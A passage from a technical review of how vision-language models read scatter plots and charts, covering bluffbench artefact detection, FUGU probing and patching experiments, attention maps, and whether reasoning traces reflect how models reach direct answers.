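In one plot, body mass index and cholesterol form a noisy cloud, but about 30 points lie exactly on a straight line because someone filled in missing values with a formula. An earlier version had about 50 such points, and Claude Opus 4.8 consistently mentioned them. Posit found that models also tended to report other artefacts once these were slightly more obvious. It concludes that the models failed to detect the subtle versions, rather than detecting them and leaving them out of their descriptions.

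This diagnosis is the opposite of the one for the original test, but the two are compatible. In January, the models could read a trend but reported a different one, whereas in July the pattern was at the limit of what they could extract from the image. The evidence for the July diagnosis is less direct, because a model might detect 30 aligned points but treat them as too minor to mention, yet mention 50. The follow-up question, "what do you see?", only partly guards against this, since the model still chooses what to report. Asking whether any points lie exactly on a line would test detection more directly.

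Without being asked, the models added a fitted line and a shaded band to some plots, and nearly all of them found artefacts less often in those plots. Claude Fable 5 was correct on about a quarter of plots without these additions and on none with them, while Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from about a quarter to less than a tenth. The line may have covered the evidence or supplied a summary that the models repeated. But the models may also have added it more often to plots whose artefacts were already harder to find. Drawing every plot with and without the additions would show whether they caused the drop.

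### What older results still support

The best mocked score rose from 12 to 73 per cent between models released nine months apart. Leading models described familiar plots from expectation in November 2025, but by June 2026 that was no longer true of the best models. Scores on other tests of data analysis also rose quickly. Plotly's *Two Years of LLM Progress on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that no model earned an A on the company's 43-question exam until July 2026, and that by November four models passed every question.

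Much of the evidence on how VLMs explain their answers comes from open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters or commercial models from 2024 and 2025, so the error rates it reports are a poor guide to how current leading models perform. Model size alone does not reliably predict performance either. Gemma 4 26B A4B, which can run on a high-end laptop, scored slightly higher in the mocked condition than GPT-5.2, a flagship model released three months earlier.

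The older results still hold for the models that produced them, and any system that runs on one of those models has the same weaknesses. A high bluffbench score also does not mean that every claim a model makes about a plot is reliable. If a model reports the rising trend for cars, its description depends on the overall arrangement of the points, but the model could still attribute a query point's class to the majority of its neighbours when it had used only one of them. Since bluffbench is public, anyone who relies on a model's descriptions can at least run the test on that model with their own prompts.

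## FUGU: tracing how a model reads a scatter plot internally

When a VLM misstates the position of a point, its vision encoder may have failed to record the position, its language model may have failed to obtain it from the encoder, or the language model may have obtained it and then written something else. The reply looks the same in each case. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these failures by combining a new test, FUGU (Fundamentals of Graph Understanding), with measurements inside three open models.

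FUGU pairs 3,968 questions with 768 generated scatter plots. Each plot has 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 points at random whole-number positions on an 8-by-8 grid, with axes running from 0 to 8. Every point in a plot has a different combination of shape and colour, so a question can refer to "the red triangle". The table shows accuracy in per cent for the three models and two commercial ones.

| Task | Question | LLaMA-3.2 11B | LLaVA-OneVision 7B | InternVL3 14B | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
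|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | How many points are there? | 63.5 | 65.8 | 63.9 | 99.2 | 99.5 |
| Position | What are a point's coordinates? | 63.9 | 41.9 | 91.5 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| Distance | How far apart are two points? | 56.6 | 33.8 | 69.7 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Extremum | Which point has the largest or smallest x or y value? | 50.8 | 66.3 | 80.5 | 69.6 | 96.4 |
| Mean | What is the average position of all the points? | 43.5 | 52.5 | 22.0 | 19.7 | 81.6 |

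Across all questions, InternVL3 scored 69.3 per cent, LLaVA-OneVision 55.7 and LLaMA-3.2 55. Their accuracy at counting points fell from 100 per cent with one point to zero with sixteen. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash read positions almost perfectly in 2025, so the misreadings that FUGU traces are a problem of smaller open models. GPT-5's low score on calculating means probably has another cause, perhaps the limit of 1,000 tokens per reply.

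### Supplying the correct coordinates

LLaMA-3.2 and InternVL3 often list the coordinates of the points and then calculate with them, so an error in the list can carry over into the answer. When the models were asked only to list the coordinates, LLaMA-3.2's accuracy fell from 91 per cent on the simplest plots to 20 per cent on crowded ones. LLaVA-OneVision's fell from 60 to 20 per cent, while InternVL3's stayed close to perfect.

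To test whether these errors cause the wrong answers, Tartaglini and colleagues wrote the beginning of the model's reply, using either the model's own list of coordinates or the correct list. In one example with eight points, the model's list had three positions wrong. That list placed both the blue square and the blue triangle at (1, 3), so they tied for the smallest x value. The triangle was actually at (2, 1), so only the square was correct.

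Giving LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision the correct coordinates substantially improved their accuracy across the five tasks. Coordinates the models listed themselves helped much less and sometimes lowered accuracy, so the gain came from having the correct values, not from listing them. The accuracy of InternVL3, which already listed coordinates well, changed little. Part of the gain is trivial because the correct list contains the answers to position questions, but the model still has to work out the answers to extremum and mean questions.

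Distance questions were an exception for LLaMA-3.2, which did no better on them with the correct coordinates. It applied the right formula but often missed the result by one unit, probably because it made mistakes with squares and square roots. In one reply it correctly reached √17 (about 4.1) but then wrote that the nearest whole number was 5. The grading accepted distances rounded up or down, so 5 counted as correct.

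Supplying the correct coordinates lowered accuracy on four further tasks, whatever the number of points in the plot (16 to 128). The models had to judge the strength of a correlation, choose the type of curve that fits the data, find an outlier, or decide which of two clusters a query point most likely belongs to. When they weren't given coordinates, the models never listed them on these tasks, and they assigned the query point to the right cluster in 74.8 per cent (LLaMA-3.2), 82.9 per cent (LLaVA-OneVision) and 91.5 per cent (InternVL3) of cases.

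The cluster task is the closest of the nine to classifying a point in a t-SNE plot. The models may have lost track of such long lists of coordinates. The supplied text may also have discouraged further reasoning, since the example in Tartaglini and colleagues' paper ends with an instruction to respond only with the answer.

### Reading positions with a linear probe

A VLM processes its input in a series of stages called layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers for every token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to recover a fact from these numbers. If *h* is the list of numbers from one layer, the probe computes a score for each possible value *v* of a coordinate,

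score(v) = w_v · h + b_v,

and chooses the value with the highest score. Training sets the weights w_v and the constants b_v but leaves the VLM unchanged. If the probe succeeds on new images, the layer contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

Tartaglini and colleagues trained 16 probes per layer, one for each combination of shape and colour. They used 1,200 plots for training and 400 for testing. The test plots placed the target at 16 positions it had never occupied in training, so the probes could not succeed by memorising whole positions. In the vision encoders of all three models, the probes recovered every position correctly, even in crowded plots that the models usually misread.

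The probes did worse in the language model. In LLaVA-OneVision, accuracy dropped sharply and did not recover. In LLaMA-3.2 it rose from layer to layer but never reached the encoder's level, and in InternVL3 it stayed fairly high. The gap in LLaMA-3.2 was even wider for the distance between two points, where probes were perfect in the encoder but largely failed in the language model. Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that the main fault is in the handoff from the vision encoder to the language model. Tartaglini, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) repeated this conclusion in a conference abstract with the same title.

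Tartaglini and colleagues acknowledge that a probe's perfect accuracy does not show that the model uses the information. It also does not show that the encoder has read the coordinates. The encoder's output is arranged by patch, and the plots shown to the models all had the same axes. If the probes' plots did too, a probe only had to learn, for example, that a red star in a certain patch is at (3, 5), whereas the VLM has to work out the coordinates from the axis labels.

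Probes can also learn shortcuts. Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, trained probes to predict the colour of node A in diagrams of nodes and arrows. Some were almost perfect because they output whatever colour appeared in a patch, without identifying node A. Adding training diagrams without node A, labelled "absent", solved the problem.

### Copying activity between runs

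Activation patching tests whether a model uses a piece of internal activity. Suppose two plots differ only in the position of a red star, which is at (2, 3) in the first and (6, 5) in the second. A researcher runs the model on both plots with the question "Where is the red star?", copies the activity at the star's location from the second run into the first, and lets the first run continue. If the model now answers (6, 5), its answer depends on the copied activity.

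Tartaglini and colleagues patched the vision encoder in this way. At the first layer, copying only the tokens that cover the points changed the answer every time. This is little more than a check on the method, because the tokens have not yet exchanged information and copying them amounts to replacing the image. In deeper layers, copying the tokens that cover the points worked less often, while the other tokens mattered as much as before or more. Copying the whole layer worked better than copying either group alone. The encoder therefore spreads information about the points across the image, including to tokens that cover empty space.

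These results show that the answers depend on the plotted points, but they don't show how the models get from a point to a number. Niu, Zhu and Che (2026), in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, come closer to explaining that process, using bar charts. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, which read about 97 per cent of the bars correctly. They used invented words as labels so that the models could not know the values in advance.

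In one experiment, they altered a bar's height by one step on the axis and patched activity from the original chart into the run on the altered one. Let M be the log-probability of the original answer minus that of the altered answer. The effect of a patch is

R = (M_patched − M_altered) / (M_original − M_altered),

which is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it fully restores the original preference. Patching the area around the top of the bar, where the two charts differ, gave an average R of 0.78 in Qwen2.5-VL and 0.94 in InternVL3.5. Patching the unchanged body of the bar gave only 0.33 and 0.49, although it replaced more than twice as many tokens.

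Another experiment combined a model's internal activity from different charts. Suppose a bar reads 10 on an axis with steps of 5. In a second chart the bar is one step taller and reads 15, and in a third the bar has its original height but the axis numbers are doubled, so it reads 20. Niu and colleagues copied the activity for the bar from the second chart and the activity for the axis from the third into a run on the first. A taller bar on a doubled axis reads 30, a value that none of the three charts shows. Qwen2.5-VL ranked this combined value above the other three candidates in 90.8 per cent of 500 such sets, and InternVL3.5 in 99.6 per cent.

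A model that only recalled a value or copied the nearest axis label could not do this. The result is good evidence that both models combine the height of a bar with the scale of the axis, as an analysis of the chart requires. But the experiment used only sets in which both models had read all four charts correctly (4,903 of the 10,000 generated), so it does not explain why the models misread other charts.

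### Where the information goes unused

The probes behind the handoff conclusion did not have quite comparable inputs. The encoder probe received the activity of every image patch, while Tartaglini and colleagues describe using the tokens of the task prompt for the language model. LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3 also pass visual tokens to the language model. If the probe excluded those, the position may have survived the handoff without reaching the words of the question.

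In Yoshida and colleagues' diagrams, the information did reach the language model. Qwen3-VL 8B identified the direction of an arrow in only 53.9 per cent of cases, where guessing would give 50. Yet probes could decode the direction inside the language model, most clearly at the words that name the two nodes. Across all the features tested, probes were about as accurate at the start of the language model as at the end of the vision encoder. This model therefore seems to fail in how its language model uses the information. When the researchers corrupted activity from which probes could decode a feature, the model's answers got worse for some features but not all, so it was using only part of what the probes could find.

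Training can also correct much of the misreading. After Tartaglini and colleagues trained the models on 100,000 examples, LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on positions rose from 41.9 to 88.0 per cent and LLaMA-3.2's from 63.9 to 91.7. Across all nine tasks, the three models reached only 78 to 86 per cent, and the researchers take this as a sign that the design of current VLMs limits them. However, the models scored 98 to 99 per cent on their training examples, so they may instead have failed to generalise.

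Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how often this kind of failure occurs with photographs. They asked two VLMs about the colour, material or shape of an object and, when a model answered wrongly, used probes to check whether its visual tokens contained the right answer. They estimate that the evidence was present but unused in 84.4 per cent of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0 per cent of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's.

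Because probes can miss evidence that is present and detect evidence that is absent, Veikherman and colleagues also calculated a lower bound on the share of errors in which the model had the evidence but failed to use it. They made the object harder to see, for example by blurring it, and measured how often the probe found no evidence. Suppose the probe finds none in 15 per cent of errors with the original images and in 60 per cent with the blurred ones. If it finds none at least as often when the evidence is truly absent as when the object is blurred, then at most 15/60, or 25 per cent, of the errors lacked the evidence, and at least 75 per cent were failures to use it. The lower bounds were 77.5 per cent for LLaVA and 61.0 per cent for Qwen.

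The researchers then increased the weight that the models placed on the object. This corrected errors twice as often when the probe had found evidence as when it had not, which supports the view that the evidence was available to the models.

Expectations may be one reason a model leaves evidence unused. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines images in which the number of objects or parts differs from the familiar one. When a Qwen model answered with the familiar number, probes at an intermediate layer strongly favoured the true number in 49.8 per cent of cases for the 3-billion-parameter version and 62.5 per cent for the 7-billion one. In later layers, the familiar number became the favoured one. Something similar may have happened in bluffbench, where models could read a reversed trend but reported the usual one.

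### What a misstated position shows

An explanation that gives a false position can still be faithful if the model calculated its answer from that position. The experiment with supplied coordinates suggests that this is common, because replacing the false values with true ones corrected many answers.

In other cases the answer can't have come from the values the model stated. When asked which point was highest, LLaMA-3.2 listed eight points with y values such as 6.5, 4.5 and 7.5. All eight values must be wrong, because FUGU places points only at whole numbers. The model then named the orange square, which was not in its list, and the judge marked the answer correct. The model may have used the plot in a way its explanation does not describe, or it may have guessed.

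So stating a false position doesn't show that a model ignored the plot. For example, a false statement that the query point is closer to a green point than to a blue one could come from misreading the plot or from making little use of it. Correcting the stated distance and letting the model continue would help distinguish these cases, provided the explanation comes before the answer.

### Maps of influence

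Probes and patches test information that the researcher has chosen in advance. In *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models*, Dong and Crisan (2025) instead mapped which parts of a chart influence the answer. Their method uses attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on every other token. It multiplies each weight by its gradient, which measures how much a small change in the weight would affect the scores of the words in the answer. It then discards negative gradients, adds up the products and displays the totals as colours over the chart.

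Dong and Crisan applied this to four open VLMs on Mini-VLAT, a 12-question test of how well people read charts. On a question about the average internet speed in Japan, ChartGemma, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on questions about charts, answered correctly, and its map highlighted Japan's bar. The other three models answered wrongly, and their maps highlighted relevant words but no particular bar. LLaVA-1.5 seemed to answer from prior knowledge and ignore the chart.

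For ChartGemma, the maps and the answers sometimes disagreed:

- Asked which city's metro system has the most stations, the model answered Beijing. The map was strongest on Shanghai, the correct answer.
- Asked about the price of peanuts in Seoul, it gave a wrong price, although the map highlighted the right segment of the right bar.
- A question about a stacked area chart required a ratio. The map highlighted the relevant values, but the model's answer was wrong.

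In the last two cases, the model may have found the right place but misread the value or miscalculated. The metro example is harder to interpret because a map shows where the influence on the answer came from, but not what information the model took from there. The size of Shanghai's bubble could have affected the answer through a comparison that the model got wrong. Similarly, a map centred on the points around a query point could not show whether the model had counted them or used only one.

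The maps also vary with choices that should matter little. ChartGemma's map linked "decreasing" to the falling parts of a chart, but the link disappeared when Dong and Crisan replaced the word with "falling". Each layer and each word of the question produces its own map, so researchers must choose which to show. Dong and Crisan call their observations mainly qualitative and say that interpreting such maps is more of an art than a science.

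### Matching objects or relations

Most FUGU questions have one right answer, so they can show that a model failed but not which rule it followed. *Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) uses a task from developmental psychology in which a surface heuristic and an analysis of the pattern lead to different answers. It is the most direct test so far of which of the two a model uses internally, although its images are rows of geometric shapes, not data plots.

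The model is given two sample images and told that each is a "XXX". In one trial, both samples show a row of three shapes sized small, large, small, but the shapes and colours differ between the samples. The model must then choose which of two new images is also a "XXX". One has the same pattern of sizes with entirely new objects, and the other reuses objects from the samples but breaks the pattern. Young children tend to choose the image with the familiar objects, while adults tend to choose the one with the same pattern.

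Minegishi and colleagues ran each of 729 trials in both image orders, so a model that always chooses the first image scores 50 per cent. The table shows how often models chose the pattern when they answered directly and when they wrote a reasoning trace first.

| Model | Direct answer | With a reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.5% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.2% | 83.4% |
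| InternVL3-14B | 54.1% | 90.6% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 26.3% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.3% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 50.0% | 49.5% |

GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma-4-E2B usually matched objects when they answered directly, but matched patterns when they reasoned first. Reasoning first did not help every model, and the smallest Qwen model stayed at chance.

The models could have made some of these choices using a simpler rule, because the image with the right pattern contained only one kind of shape, like the samples, whereas the other image mixed shapes. But when Minegishi and colleagues removed this difference, the rates of six models changed by less than 2 points. However, the perfect scores partly reflect how easy the patterns are. When the samples shared only the number of objects, GPT-5.4 chose the matching number in 82.5 per cent of trials.

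To see how the choice arises, the researchers compared the models' internal activity for the four images at each layer. In the early layers of Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, activity for the samples resembled activity for the image with the same objects. In later layers, it resembled activity for the image with the same pattern. This switch came earlier in the larger model and did not occur in the 0.8-billion-parameter model. A model that answers by pattern can therefore also represent the surface match, but its answer follows the later representation.

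The researchers then used activation patching in Gemma-4-26B to identify a few attention heads, small units that move information between tokens, that strongly affected the choice. They switched off the heads that most favoured the pattern and repeated 30 difficult trials in both orders.

| Heads switched off | Direct answer | With a reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| The strongest | 86.7% | 100.0% |
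| The three strongest | 50.0% | 100.0% |

Without the three heads, direct answers fell to chance, but the same model still chose the pattern every time when it reasoned first. The model therefore seems to reach the answer by a different internal route when it reasons in words. Minegishi and colleagues leave open how that route works. The result comes from one model and 60 judgements per condition, but it means that a reasoning trace may describe how the model answers when it writes a trace and reveal nothing about how it answers directly.

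The patterns in these trials consist of colours and sizes, while the class of a query point depends on distances and on how many neighbours the model uses. For scatter plots, researchers could use variants of the earlier five-point plot, look for heads that favour each answer, and switch those heads off with and without a reasoning trace.
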